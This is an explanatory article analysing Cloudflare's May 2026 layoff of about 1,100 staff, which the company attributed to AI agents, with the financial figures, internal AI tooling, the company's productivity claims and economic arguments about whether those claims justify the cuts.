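# Cloudflare's May 2026 job cuts and the dispute over whether AI caused them

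## What Cloudflare is and what it announced on 7 May 2026

Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company based in San Francisco. Its servers sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. On 7 May 2026 the company announced that it would cut more than 1,100 jobs, about a fifth of its workforce. The same afternoon, it reported that revenue had grown 34% in a year.

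Cloudflare's leaders attributed the cuts to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in several steps, using software tools, with little human direction. They said agents had changed how employees worked, and denied that the aim was to save money. Sceptics pointed instead to earlier hiring, falling margins and the cost of AI itself. The shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day. Cloudflare cut a fifth of its staff while its sales were growing fast, whereas companies that make cuts that large usually do so because sales are falling. People still disagree about why Cloudflare made the cut.

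### The company

Cloudflare runs a network of servers in 335 cities that handles traffic for other companies' and people's websites. When a website owner signs up, visitors' requests go first to a nearby Cloudflare server, which can answer from a stored copy of the page, pass the request on to the owner's server, or refuse it if it looks like part of an attack. By Cloudflare's own count, roughly 20% of the web's traffic passes through its network.

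The company sells other services from the same servers. Some protect businesses' internal networks and control which data each employee can reach. Another, Workers, lets software developers run their own programs, including AI programs, on Cloudflare's machines. Cloudflare also built its internal AI tools on Workers.

Millions of websites and applications use the network, and many of them use it for free, on capacity that would otherwise be idle. Cloudflare had about 332,000 paying customers at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Small businesses mostly sign up online and pay by credit card. Large organisations sign contracts and bring in most of the money. The 4,416 customers who paid more than $100,000 a year accounted for 72% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Corporate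 Overview*, 38% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay for its services.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, and Michelle Zatlyn, its president, co-founded the company. Thomas Seifert is its chief financial officer.

Cloudflare has never made an annual profit under standard accounting rules. In 2025 it lost $102.3 million on revenue of $2,167.9 million. Yet according to Ticker League, a website that collects figures from company filings, its workforce grew every year, from 1,270 employees in 2019 to 5,156 in 2025, with 893 added in 2025.

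When Prince discussed the cuts with investors on 7 May, he said, "We've never done something like this in Cloudflare's history." People Matters, a human resources trade publication, called it the first mass layoff in the company's 16 years. Cloudflare's annual headcount totals are consistent with this, though they would not reveal a small round of dismissals in a year of growth.

### The afternoon of 7 May

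The news came out shortly after the New York Stock Exchange closed at 1 pm Pacific time. Prince and Zatlyn emailed the whole staff and then posted the email on the company's blog, where its timestamp corresponds to 1:15 pm Pacific (Cloudflare, 2026). Prince also shared it on X, The American Bazaar reported.

The email opened by announcing that Cloudflare would cut more than 1,100 employees worldwide. In *Building for the future*, Prince and Zatlyn attributed the cuts to the spread of AI agents through the company's work and said that they were not a judgement on anyone's performance. They promised every employee an individual email "within the next hour", signed by both founders, explaining how the change affected them. Those who were leaving would receive it at both their personal and work addresses. The founders had decided against letting the news reach staff gradually through managers.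 They also set out severance terms, said that they did not want to do this again "for the foreseeable future", and told staff that an all-hands meeting would follow.

They also said they were about to join the 2 pm investor call. If the general email went out just before the blog post, the promised hour ended at about 2:15, so some employees may still have been waiting to hear about their own jobs when Prince began speaking to investors.

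Cloudflare also announced the cuts to the markets in two formal documents. In its results release, Cloudflare (2026) put them after the financial highlights, under the heading "Operating Model Evolution". It described them as part of a move to an "agentic AI-first operating model", its name for organising the company on the assumption that AI agents do much of the internal work. The release put the cut at "approximately 1,100 people", slightly softer than the "more than 1,100" in the email.

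The other document was Cloudflare's *Form 8-K* (2026). US listed companies use this form to tell the SEC about important events between regular reports. The filing said Cloudflare would cut "approximately 20%" of its current workforce and gave the expected cost. It also listed as a risk to the plan that employees might not get the benefits Cloudflare expected from AI and automation tools. Lawyers routinely put such warnings in filings, so this one is not a sign that Cloudflare privately doubted those benefits.

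The investor call began at 2 pm Pacific. Zatlyn was on the line, but the transcript of Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) shows Prince and Seifert speaking. Prince discussed the quarter's growth and seven customer contracts before the job cuts. Seifert began with the cuts, saying they included every function and region but would barely affect salespeople with personal revenue targets.

Three of the seven bank and brokerage analysts who asked questions raised the restructuring. Matthew Hedberg of RBC asked why the company was doing it now, after such a strong quarter. Adam Borg of Stifel brought up the price of AI coding tools and, as far as one can tell from the garbled transcript, asked how much of the cut was meant to offset it. Saket Kalia of Barclays asked about the net effect on operating expenses. Prince returned to the subject in his closing remarks, saying, "This isn't about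 us saving costs."

### The first-quarter results

Cloudflare reports most of its results in two versions, and the difference matters for almost every argument about the cuts. The GAAP figures follow generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules. For the non-GAAP figures, the company leaves out items such as stock pay and restructuring charges. These are the main numbers for the quarter that ended on 31 March 2026, beside those of a year earlier.

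| | First quarter 2026 | First quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $639.8 million | $479.1 million |
| Gross margin, GAAP | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Gross margin, non-GAAP | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Operating result, GAAP | loss of $62.0 million | loss of $53.2 million |
| Operating result, non-GAAP | profit of $73.1 million | profit of $56.0 million |
| Net result, GAAP | loss of $22.9 million | loss of $38.5 million |
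| Free cash flow | $84.1 million | $52.9 million |

Cloudflare made an operating loss of $62.0 million or an operating profit of $73.1 million, depending almost entirely on whether stock pay is counted as an expense. Stock pay and the payroll taxes on it account for $127.5 million of the $135.1 million difference. Like many technology companies, Cloudflare pays its staff partly in its own shares. This uses little cash, but it gives employees part of the business that would otherwise belong to existing shareholders, so standard accounting rules count it as an expense.

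Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the service, such as running the network. It fell over the year because those costs grew by 59% while revenue grew by 34%. According to the call transcript, Seifert said the margin fell by 130 basis points, or 1.3 percentage points, but the figures in the results release show a fall of 4.3 points.

Free cash flow is cash from operations ($158.3 million this quarter) minus spending on equipment ($65.2 million) and on building software for the company's own use ($9.0 million). It can be positive while the GAAP result is a loss, partly because stock pay uses little cash and many customers pay in advance. The rise from a year earlier looks better than it was because about two-thirds of it came from buying less equipment, and Seifert said that network spending, 9% of revenue in the first quarter, would be 14% or 15%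 for the whole year.

Investors judge results like these against two sets of forecasts. Consensus is the average forecast of the analysts who follow the company. AP (2026) took its averages from Zacks, an investment research firm, whose analysts had expected revenue of $621.9 million and adjusted earnings of 23 cents a share. Cloudflare beat both, with $639.8 million and 25 cents. (The GAAP figure was a loss of 7 cents a share.)

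In its guidance, the company's own forecast of its coming results, Cloudflare expected second-quarter revenue of $664 million to $665 million, which would be 30% growth, down from 34%. That was less than analysts had hoped for, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare beats on earnings* (2026), published the same day.

The forecast for the full year, on the other hand, went up:

| Guidance for 2026 | February | 7 May |
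|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,785–2,795 million | $2,805–2,813 million |
| Operating profit, non-GAAP | $378–382 million | $418–421 million |

Cloudflare had raised the midpoint of its February revenue forecast by $19 million and the midpoint of its profit forecast by $39.5 million. The larger increase in profit means the company planned to spend about $20 million less in 2026, on a non-GAAP basis, than it had planned three months earlier.

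### How large the cut was

The "about 20%" figure matches what Seifert told investors, that Cloudflare had approximately 5,500 employees at the end of March, since 1,100 is 20% of that. Press reports mostly used the last figure in an annual report, 5,156 full-time employees at the end of December, which makes the cut 21%. NDTV's *Cloudflare Founders Say Work Has “Fundamentally Changed” As Layoffs Hit 1,100+ Employees*, for instance, described the cut as "roughly one-fifth" of 5,156.

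The March figure is the better one, since it is closer to the workforce that Cloudflare was actually cutting. The difference between the two also shows that the company was still growing until shortly before the announcement. Headcount rose by something like 340 in the first three months of the year, most of the new hires being in sales. (The sum is rough. The March number is rounded, and Seifert did not say whether it covered only full-time staff, as the December one does.)

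Cutting 1,100 of 5,500 jobs leaves about 4,400 employees, slightly more than the 4,263 Cloudflare had at the end of 2024. The cut therefore reversed a bit more than a year of headcount growth.

### The expected cost and the timetable

Cloudflare estimated that the job cuts would lead to a restructuring charge, the one-time cost of a reorganisation, of $140 million to $150 million. It expected $105 million to $110 million of this to be cash for notice periods, severance pay, benefits and related costs. The other $35 million to $40 million was for shares. Employees who receive stock pay normally get their shares in instalments, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested shares when they leave. Cloudflare let departing staff continue vesting for some months. This uses no cash, but accounting rules still require the company to record the value of the shares as an expense.

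The total comes to between $127,000 and $136,000 for each of the 1,100 people, of which just under $100,000 is cash. The total is about twice Cloudflare's non-GAAP operating profit for the first quarter. The company could easily afford it, with almost $4.2 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. Seifert said the company's expectations for free cash flow in 2026 had not changed.

The cash figure also gives a rough idea of how much the company would have paid the people it cut. Severance covered full base pay until the end of 2026, so most of the $105 million to $110 million is money that Cloudflare would otherwise have spent on their salaries over the same months. The company's planned costs for the year, excluding the restructuring charge, fell by only about $20 million. Some of the difference may be caution, as Seifert said he had tried to allow for the remaining risk in the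 guidance. Some of it was going into other people's pay. Seifert told Shaul Eyal of TD Cowen that salespeople would need fewer support staff, which freed money to hire more salespeople within the same budget. By the company's own figures, it meant to spend much of what it saved on these salaries in 2026. That is compatible with Prince's denial but does not settle what the money was for.

Cloudflare expected to record most of the charge in the second quarter, from April to June, and to have the plan "substantially complete" by the end of the third quarter, on 30 September. The individual emails went out in an afternoon, but nearly half of the staff at the end of 2025 worked outside the United States. Some of them were represented by works councils, elected bodies that give employees in many European countries a say in such decisions.

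## The company's explanation: AI agents changed how its staff work

Cloudflare's leaders argued that AI agents had made some employees much more productive, and that those employees now needed fewer colleagues to support them. Prince made the argument most fully on Cloudflare's investor call, in his answer to Hedberg. He said that the people who write code and the people who deal with customers had become far more efficient over the previous six months, and that many of the roles supporting them "aren't going to be the roles that drive companies going forward". He expected companies in every industry to find the same.

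If he was right, the strong quarter was no objection to the cuts, because a company whose work has changed has a reason to reorganise whether its sales are rising or falling. But the argument holds only if, by May 2026, agents were doing, or would soon be able to do, much of what about 1,100 people did.

### The "tipping point" of November 2025

Prince told investors that Cloudflare had spent four years selling "picks and shovels in the AI gold rush" but had been cautious about using AI itself, because it wanted to see a real return before investing much. He said the "tipping point" came in November 2025, when teams across the company began to see "massive productivity gains" and some employees became 2, 10 or even 100 times as productive. He compared the change to going from a manual screwdriver to an electric one.

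Cloudflare's chief information officer, Sam Rhea, gave a similar account in an August 2026 blog post, *How we're rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS*. During 2025 the company offered staff chatbots that answered questions and tried AI on routine code, but did not think the technology was ready to change how people worked. Rhea dated the change slightly later than Prince did, to a few days at the end of the year, when better models and better software for running them made agents good at carrying out tasks. Hundreds of employees experimented with the new tools around New Year. Soon afterwards a salesperson asked Rhea for access to about a dozen company systems to run a "SuperApp" they had built with AI.

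In *The AI engineering stack we built internally*, a Cloudflare post from 20 April 2026, Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia wrote that the company had begun a major project to bring AI into engineering eleven months earlier. That was about half a year before Prince's tipping point. Engineers' head start matters because most of Cloudflare's detailed evidence is about them.

Prince did not say how many people had become 10 or 100 times as productive, or how he measured it. Someone who writes a report in five minutes instead of a day does that task about 100 times faster, but may not get 100 times as much done in a week.

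The closest thing to a measure of output that Cloudflare published before the cuts is a count of merge requests. A merge request is a set of code changes that an engineer submits for review before it joins the main program. Thakur and colleagues reported that the four-week average had risen 55%, from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700, and that the weekly count peaked at 10,952 in March. That is a big rise for a company whose headcount grew by about 7% in the first quarter, but it is far below 2, 10 or 100 times. Merge requests also vary in size, and some came from the AI project itself. The engineers had AI write an instruction file for each of roughly 3,900 code repositories, and their system opened a merge request for each file.

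### What the usage figures measure

The figure that headlines picked up was the growth in AI use. Prince and Zatlyn wrote that Cloudflare's usage had increased "by more than 600% in the last three months alone", which means that it had grown at least sevenfold. Neither the email nor Prince's remarks on the call gave a unit. The founders could have been counting users, requests or tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure and price the use of their models. These can grow at very different rates, since an agent that reads fifty documents to complete one task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a short question. They did not give a starting level either, and for a company that had been cautious until a few months earlier it was probably low. What the figure does establish is that employees were using AI much more than before. (Prince told Borg that the company's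 AI costs had gone up as well.)

Prince also said that 97% of research and development staff used AI coding tools. This is a count of people, so an engineer who hands whole tasks to an agent and one who asks it an occasional question may both be in it. Thakur and colleagues had put the share at 93% less than three weeks earlier, and they gave more detail: 3,683 employees used the tools, about 60% of the company. They described the period as the last 30 days at the start of their post and as 5 February to 15 April in the table at the end. Over ten weeks, more occasional users would count. Either way, nearly everyone in research and development had taken up the tools, while about four in ten employees overall had not. (The 60% assumes about 6,100 employees, some 600 more than Seifert's figure for the end of March. The larger number may include contractors.)

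The claim with the most data behind it is that AI agents reviewed 100% of the code that research and development staff contributed to the production systems Cloudflare's customers rely on. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains the process. When an engineer opens a merge request, a program sorts it by size and by whether it touches security-sensitive files. A small fix goes to one AI reviewer and a coordinator, which is also an AI model. A large or sensitive change goes to up to seven reviewers that specialise in areas such as security, performance and documentation. The coordinator removes duplicate and doubtful findings, posts a single comment, and approves or blocks the change.

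Between 10 March and 9 April the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, and half of the reviews took less than four minutes. Engineers had often waited hours for a first review from a colleague. Agents were therefore already doing this work at scale before the cuts. But the engineers who built the system wrote that it "isn't a replacement for human code review, at least not yet". It struggled to judge whether a change suited the overall design or would break other systems that depended on the code. Thakur and colleagues also limited the 100% figure to repositories on the company's standard pipeline for testing and releasing code.

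Engineers overrode the AI reviewer on only 0.6% of merge requests. The designers deliberately biased the system towards approval, and nobody needs to override an approval, even a wrong one, so this rate does not mean the reviewer was 99.4% accurate. The number of faults that reached customers would be a better test. According to the transcript *Cloudflare Day 2026* (2026), Prince said at the June investor day that the rate of incidents "just falls off a cliff" once an agent trained on ten years of past incidents began checking changes, though he gave no numbers. Fewer incidents would save engineers some repair time, but would affect jobs in other departments much less directly.

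The company gave one figure for AI use outside product and engineering. Prince said on the call that employees in those departments, "from HR to marketing", ran thousands of AI sessions each day. The founders' email used the same phrase but included engineering. In a company of about 5,500 people, a few thousand sessions a day is less than one per employee. A session could be an agent preparing a financial report or someone asking for a summary of their inbox. The count also does not separate work a colleague would otherwise have done from work nobody would have done.

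### How Cloudflare OS works

Staff outside engineering mostly run agents through Cloudflare OS, the company's internal system for using agents on its own data. Prince called it a "harness", meaning the software around an AI model that gives it instructions, tools and somewhere to work. From Rhea's account and that of Jones and Carter, in *Cloudflare OS*, a product post that also appeared in August, a typical task goes like this:

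1. An employee logs in through a web browser. The agent runs on Cloudflare's servers, so it carries on after the employee closes the laptop.
2. The employee types a request or picks a "skill", a file of written instructions for a recurring job such as preparing a sales proposal. In May, Cloudflare had hundreds of centrally managed skill files, and teams had written many more for themselves.
3. The agent reads the instructions, along with shared notes on the company's terms and procedures, and works out what information it needs.
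4. It fetches that information through MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Each server stands in front of a company system, such as the customer database, and gives the agent a list of what it can look up or do there. The agent has no more access than the employee has.
5. Every call to an AI model passes through a gateway, which logs it and can send simple work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one.
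6. The agent produces a document, a set of slides, a chart or a small app. The employee remains responsible for it, under a company rule that "the human owns the output".

Writing the skills took a lot of human work. To find out what was worth automating, Rhea's department invited staff to send tasks they did not want to do to a "magic AI email bot". A small team read the emails and did the tasks with AI tools, a job Rhea called "miserable". For a while, therefore, colleagues were doing some of the work that employees outside engineering thought was automated. After thousands of these sessions, the team knew which requests recurred and could write instructions for them.

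The company said finance was one of the departments that agents had changed the most. Seifert told investors in June that "roles are collapsing" in his finance team, as agents took over work on accounts receivable (collecting what customers owe) and revenue recognition (deciding in which period to count a sale). He did not describe the steps or say how much of the work people still did.

Rhea did describe the steps of one of his own tasks, checking on the IT help desk. Every morning he used to download data on employees' help requests, put it into a spreadsheet, make charts, and then click through each request from overnight. With the first version of Cloudflare OS, he ran a skill that had an agent fetch the data through an MCP server, write the report and draft replies. This worked, but the agent used thousands of tokens every day to recreate a report that hardly changed. In the version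 released in August, he described the charts once and an agent wrote a small program to draw them. The program loads the report without using an AI model. He can still ask a model to draft replies, which he reviews before sending.

Rhea saved part of his morning, though he did not say that the help desk needed fewer people. The example also shows a weakness in the 600% figure. Token use for the daily report fell to zero when the automation improved, because an ordinary program replaced an agent that had been redoing the same work. Some of the sevenfold growth in the spring may have come from agents repeating work in this way.

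A sales example from the investor day fits Prince's argument better. Salespeople used to research a customer by hand before a meeting and ask colleagues in competitive intelligence or marketing for help with slides. If the meeting went well, they booked time with a solution architect, a technical specialist who works out which products the customer needs and how to connect them. Rhea described Cloudflare OS producing the research, the slides and a proposed design within minutes. If salespeople can rely on what it produces, they need less help from those colleagues. Rhea did not say how often they could rely on it, or how much of the colleagues' time these requests had taken.

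According to Jones and Carter, Cloudflare gave every employee access to the first version of the system in May 2026, the month of the cuts. Some teams had it earlier, since Prince described it on 7 May as already in use. But when the company decided which roles it no longer needed, it had little or no experience of the whole workforce using the system.

### From heavy use to fewer jobs

Cloudflare's public argument is that employees use agents heavily, that agents make programmers and salespeople more productive, and that those people then need less support, so the company can do without 1,100 roles. The usage figures are good evidence that employees used agents a lot, and the merge requests are some evidence that programmers got more done. But the argument lacks evidence that agents had taken over the tasks of the people who were leaving.

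Such evidence would show what people in a given role did all week, how much of that work agents were handling by May, and who would do the rest. For a finance team, it might be the share of customer invoices that agents now chased and the hours this saved. Cloudflare gave no such evidence when it announced the cuts. When a reporter for Fortune (2026) asked for comment later that month, the company pointed to the founders' email and to a newspaper article in which Prince explained which roles were cut.

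Rhea's August post comes closest to giving such a number. He estimated that sales staff had saved more than 10,000 hours in the previous month on manual tasks such as planning territories and writing proposals. At about 160 working hours a month, that is the time of some 60 full-time employees. The saving is useful, and other departments would add to it, but the figure is the company's own estimate and dates from three months after the cuts.

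Prince may have meant that the cut was a bet on what agents would soon be able to do, not that they were already doing all of this work. He told Hedberg that some roles "just aren't the roles that we need for the future", and the founders wrote of "reimagining" every role. This claim is more defensible, because the models had improved quickly and Cloudflare's managers could see far more of the company's daily work than outsiders could. It is also more modest than the email's statement that the way Cloudflare works "has fundamentally changed".

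Even when AI clearly speeds up a task, the gain in finished products may be smaller. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They looked at tools that suggest code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

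With all three kinds of tool, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install). Eastwood explained in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software themselves. With only the other two kinds of tool, commits rose by 140%, so the gap between commits and releases is a little smaller on a like-for-like comparison.

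Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that comes after coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At 0.25, extra code adds little without more of that human work, and in their model even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

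Cloudflare's figures resemble those in the middle of this chain. Its 55% rise in merge requests is close to the 65% rise in pull requests (GitHub's name for the same thing) that the economists found for agents working alongside developers. Those agents raised releases by 20%. The comparison is rough, since Cloudflare's figure is a company total and the economists' is an average effect on people who adopted a tool. The study also leaves out software that companies write only for their own use. Cloudflare had automated part of code review, one of the bottlenecks the economists identify, so more of the gain may have reached customers there than in the study, but the company did not publish a count of releases that would show this.

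The study offers support for arguments both for and against the job cuts. If people are the bottleneck after the code is written, faster coding makes their work more valuable, and a company that removes them could lose much of what it gained. But Eastwood's article, based partly on an interview with Demirer, calls smaller teams an "obvious first step" for companies whose developers use AI. It then recommends putting more resources into the later stages by retraining staff, hiring, or running more teams. This supports reorganising a company around AI, as Cloudflare said it was doing, but doesn't imply that Cloudflare needs a fifth fewer people.

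### Why one large cut

Prince and Zatlyn said they made the whole cut at once because repeated small cuts, or a reorganisation spread over several quarters, would leave employees anxious for months and slow down the company's work. They said a single cut would give those who were leaving an immediate answer and those who stayed some stability. Prince added on the call that roles were changing so much that "you've got to do something dramatic" to make the shift.

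These are sensible reasons for making a cut quickly once its size is known, but they do not help a company choose the size. A company that automates one department at a time can see how well the agents do the work before it removes more roles, and it can stop if they do it badly. Cloudflare gave up that chance in exchange for a shorter period of uncertainty. That makes sense if its leaders already had a good idea of what agents could take over, but they published less about this than about any other point.

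### "Not a cost-cutting exercise"

The founders wrote that the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise", and Prince said nearly the same to investors. Cloudflare's growth and ample cash gave this claim some support, as did Prince's guess that the company would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. A company that mainly wanted a smaller payroll would not plan to rebuild it within a year or so. By the company's account, it was replacing some kinds of employee with others.

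Seifert's presentation at the June investor day was more mixed. He said the fixed ratios of support staff to salespeople that Cloudflare had used in hiring were "compressing and falling away", and repeated that the savings would pay for more salespeople. He also expected the cost of general and administrative work, which includes finance, to fall significantly, but said nothing about spending those savings elsewhere. He raised the company's long-term target for its operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating profit, from more than 20% to more than 30%. Prince's denial is believable as an account of why Cloudflare acted in May, but a month later Seifert, the chief financial officer, was telling investors to expect lower administrative costs and higher profits from the same changes.

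## Which jobs were cut: "builders", "sellers" and "measurers"

Cloudflare's leaders described the job cuts in two quite different ways. On 7 May, Seifert told investors that the cuts fell "across all functions and geographies" and hardly touched salespeople with personal revenue targets. In a Wall Street Journal opinion piece on 20 May, Prince sorted any company's staff into builders, who create products; sellers, who sell them; and measurers, who do everything else. According to HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’*, he wrote that "the vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers".

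### How well the two accounts fit

Both accounts can be true, because measurers work in every department. Engineering has managers and project coordinators as well as programmers, and sales has people who compile forecasts and calculate commissions. A cut aimed at measurers would reach every department while sparing most programmers and salespeople. It would also fit Seifert's remark that each salesperson would need fewer support staff.

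The accounts agree less about what these people did. On 7 May, Prince spoke of roles that gave "support" to the people who write code or talk to customers. Someone who designs a customer's network or writes an advertisement supports a sale but measures very little. Under the op-ed's scheme, that person is either a seller or, because the third class includes everyone left over, a measurer. So when Prince wrote that most of those who left were measurers, he may have meant little more than that few were programmers or salespeople.

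In June, Prince gave Business Insider a narrower definition of measurers: people who track, report on and coordinate the work of builders and sellers, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026). Cloudflare has not published enough for an outsider to tell whether most of the 1,100 fitted that description. Prince also did not put a number on "vast majority". If he meant 80% to 90%, between 110 and 220 builders and sellers also lost their jobs.

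No known source breaks down the cuts by function. In its securities filing of 7 May, Cloudflare (2026) divided the expected cost into cash and shares, not by department. In its August results release, Cloudflare (2026) recorded the whole $150.7 million restructuring charge on a single line instead of dividing it among sales, research and administration.

Cloudflare's layoffs included 224 people in San Francisco, about a fifth of the total, according to *Cloudflare Inc layoffs in 2026* (2026), a page on the website LayoffTracker. The site collects WARN notices, which US employers generally have to send to the state before a mass layoff and which are named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. According to LayoffTracker, Cloudflare filed its notice on the day of the announcement, and the layoffs took effect on 15 May. The Miami Herald had reported that the company did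 not say how many jobs it would cut at its San Francisco office. LayoffTracker's entry does not list the jobs these people held.

Spending by department also gives little indication of which jobs were cut. Finance, legal and other administrative staff are the clearest examples of measurers, yet Cloudflare's non-GAAP administrative costs rose by 20% between the first and second quarters, from $63.6 million to $76.3 million. Research and sales costs each rose by less than 3%. It is too early to tell from these figures whether administrators were the main target, because the cuts came midway through the second quarter. Administrative costs also include bills such as lawyers' fees as well as pay.

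### What Prince said had changed

Prince wanted to keep builders because he thought AI made engineers more valuable by letting each produce more. He considered sellers safe because people still control budgets and prefer to buy from other people, who can build trust, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe*. He counted staff in internal audit, revenue recognition, finance, legal, compliance, middle management and operations as measurers. He called them critical to a business, but thought AI could now do much of their work better.

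Angelo (2026) wrote in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* that middle managers bore the brunt of the cuts. Prince said this was because AI let each manager have more direct reports while still measuring and mentoring them well.

A modest increase in the number of people each manager supervises removes many management jobs. In an invented example (Cloudflare did not publish its own numbers), a company has 4,500 employees who manage nobody. With seven direct reports per manager, it needs about 640 managers for those employees, about 90 to manage those managers, and so on up, or roughly 750 in total. With ten, it needs about 500. The change cuts about 250 jobs, a third of the company's management, and reduces each employee's share of a manager's time by 30%. Whether this works depends on how managers were spending that time. Employees may get as much attention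 as before if AI takes over their managers' status reports, but they will get less if the time went to settling disputes or teaching new staff.

Other companies have been removing managers too. Korn Ferry, a consulting firm, found that about 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year, as Goldman (2026) reported. Most of that year came before November 2025, when Prince said AI reached its tipping point at Cloudflare. Companies can therefore cut managers without the kind of agents he described, so a cut in middle management is weak evidence that agents made it possible. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, announced a similar change in the same month as Cloudflare. According to The Next Web, it cut 7% of its staff and removed up to three layers of management.

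Prince said that Cloudflare had also merged its operations staff into one group serving the whole business. At many companies, each department has its own operations staff, who maintain its systems and procedures. Pooling them usually means that fewer people are needed, even without AI, because the same staff can help whichever department is busy. A central team usually knows less about each department, but Prince expected AI to supply that specialist knowledge when the group needed it.

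Marketing, which Prince described as "teeming with measurers", shrank significantly. Marketing departments employ people to track how many sales each campaign brings in, and AI agents are well suited to assembling such figures. But marketing departments also employ people to write, design and run the campaigns, and these people don't clearly fit any of Prince's three categories.

Prince said Cloudflare had consolidated teams and automated work in finance, and now closed its books faster. Closing the books means checking and finalising the accounts at the end of a month or quarter. This work is probably the easiest to automate of the areas Prince listed, because it follows set rules and leaves a record that someone can check.

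The biggest change he described was in internal audit, the team that tests whether a company's own safeguards work. They might check that nobody can both add a new supplier to the system and approve payments to it. Cloudflare's auditors used to examine a handful of risk areas each quarter. HR Reporter wrote that the company was "now moving to" having AI systems audit every business risk continuously, while People Matters reported that the change had already been made. If HR Reporter was right, Cloudflare cut measurers before it had finished building their replacement.

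Continuous auditing, which means checking every payment, can catch much more than sampling does and still leave auditors plenty of work. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments in a quarter and 100 of them are faulty. An auditor who checks 60 at random has only about a 45% chance of finding at least one faulty payment. A system that checks all 10,000 could find all 100. But if it also wrongly flags 2% of the sound payments, it will raise 198 false alarms, and somebody will have to look into nearly 300 cases.

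### Whether AI can do measurers' work

Prince wrote that AI could now measure an organisation in more detail and more precisely than even the best employees. A study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides some outside evidence for part of this claim. The study, which Angelo cited, found that AI could in theory complete most of the tasks in finance, legal and management jobs.

Even when AI could do a task in theory, few companies may have given it that task. Before a company does, someone has to connect the model to the right records, decide what it may change, and find out how often it makes mistakes. This takes time even at a company as keen on AI as Cloudflare, which opened the first version of its internal agent system to all employees only in the month of the cuts. The tasks that AI cannot do may also be the reason a job exists. A compliance officer may spend most of the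 week collecting documents, but the company employs the officer largely for the few hours spent deciding whether a deal is legal.

Still, a company can cut staff even if no model can do a whole job. If an agent does a third of six people's work, and checking the agent's work takes little time, four people can do the rest. The study therefore makes it plausible that Cloudflare needed fewer measurers. It does not support Prince's stronger claim, because a model can complete a task without doing it better than the best employees.

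### Whether more productive engineers mean more engineers

The Anthropic study also found that AI could complete most of the tasks of engineers and sales representatives. If so, AI's abilities cannot explain why Cloudflare should keep its builders and cut its measurers. Prince instead argued for keeping engineers based on how much work the company wanted done. He wrote that if an engineer could be 10 times as productive, he would hire "as many as I can find".

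That follows only if the company wants much more software. If a company's 1,000 engineers produce 1,000 new features a year and each becomes 10 times as productive, 100 engineers can produce the same 1,000 features, and the company could dismiss the other 900. It would have to want 10,000 features a year to keep all 1,000 engineers busy, and more than that to hire others. In general, employment rises only if demand for software grows by a larger factor than output per engineer.

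Demand may well grow, because features have become cheaper. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity people want rises when the price falls by 1%. If the cost of a feature falls to a tenth and the elasticity stays constant at *e*, the company wants 10 to the power *e* times as many features. The example then works out as follows:

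| Elasticity of demand | Features wanted | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3,200 | about 320 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | about 15,800 | about 1,580 |

So Prince's promise requires an elasticity above 1. In practice it has to be a little higher, because AI costs money. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and the AI that makes them 10 times as productive costs another $50,000, each feature becomes 8 times cheaper instead of 10. The company then hires more engineers only if the elasticity of demand is above about 1.1.

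A smaller gain in productivity would make the promise easier to keep. Cloudflare's engineers submitted 55% more sets of code changes in the months before the cuts. If that is how much more productive they became, the company needs to want only a little over 55% more software to start hiring. That is far more likely than a tenfold increase, though not certain. If its appetite for software grew only as fast as its revenue, at 34%, it would need about 14% fewer engineers. (The comparison is crude. Some of the 55% came from a larger staff, and a company does not need a third more code to serve a third more customers.)

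Cloudflare has better reasons than most companies to want more software. It sells software, so a new feature can bring in new customers, whereas a bank or a hospital may only want its existing systems to work. It also had a backlog. Prince told investors on 7 May that engineers had fixed bugs and cleared old technical work in the first quarter faster than Cloudflare ever had before. A backlog adds to the demand for software only until it is cleared, and then the company has to keep finding new things worth building.

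Early figures are consistent with Prince's prediction. The bank BNP Paribas estimated from LinkedIn profiles that Cloudflare went from 1,308 engineers to 1,894 in the weeks after the cuts, and The Next Web reported that Prince had confirmed the analysis. But LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect guide to a company's staff, and some of the new engineers may have been interns. More than 750 interns worked on products in a year, according to Cloudflare's *One year later* (2026). Across the technology industry, the job tracker TrueUp counted 14% more openings than a year earlier, while openings in operations, human resources and general management fell.

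The same calculation applies to measurers, and Prince's scheme is most convincing for the accountants among them. A company needs only one set of accounts, so if its accountants work faster, it needs fewer of them. But Prince himself says Cloudflare went from wanting a few risks checked each quarter to wanting all of them checked all the time, which is an enormous increase in demand for audits. If AI had made auditors 10 times as productive, his reasoning about engineers would have been a reason to hire more auditors. To justify having fewer, he must also claim that AI can do most of an audit without them.

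### What Drucker wrote

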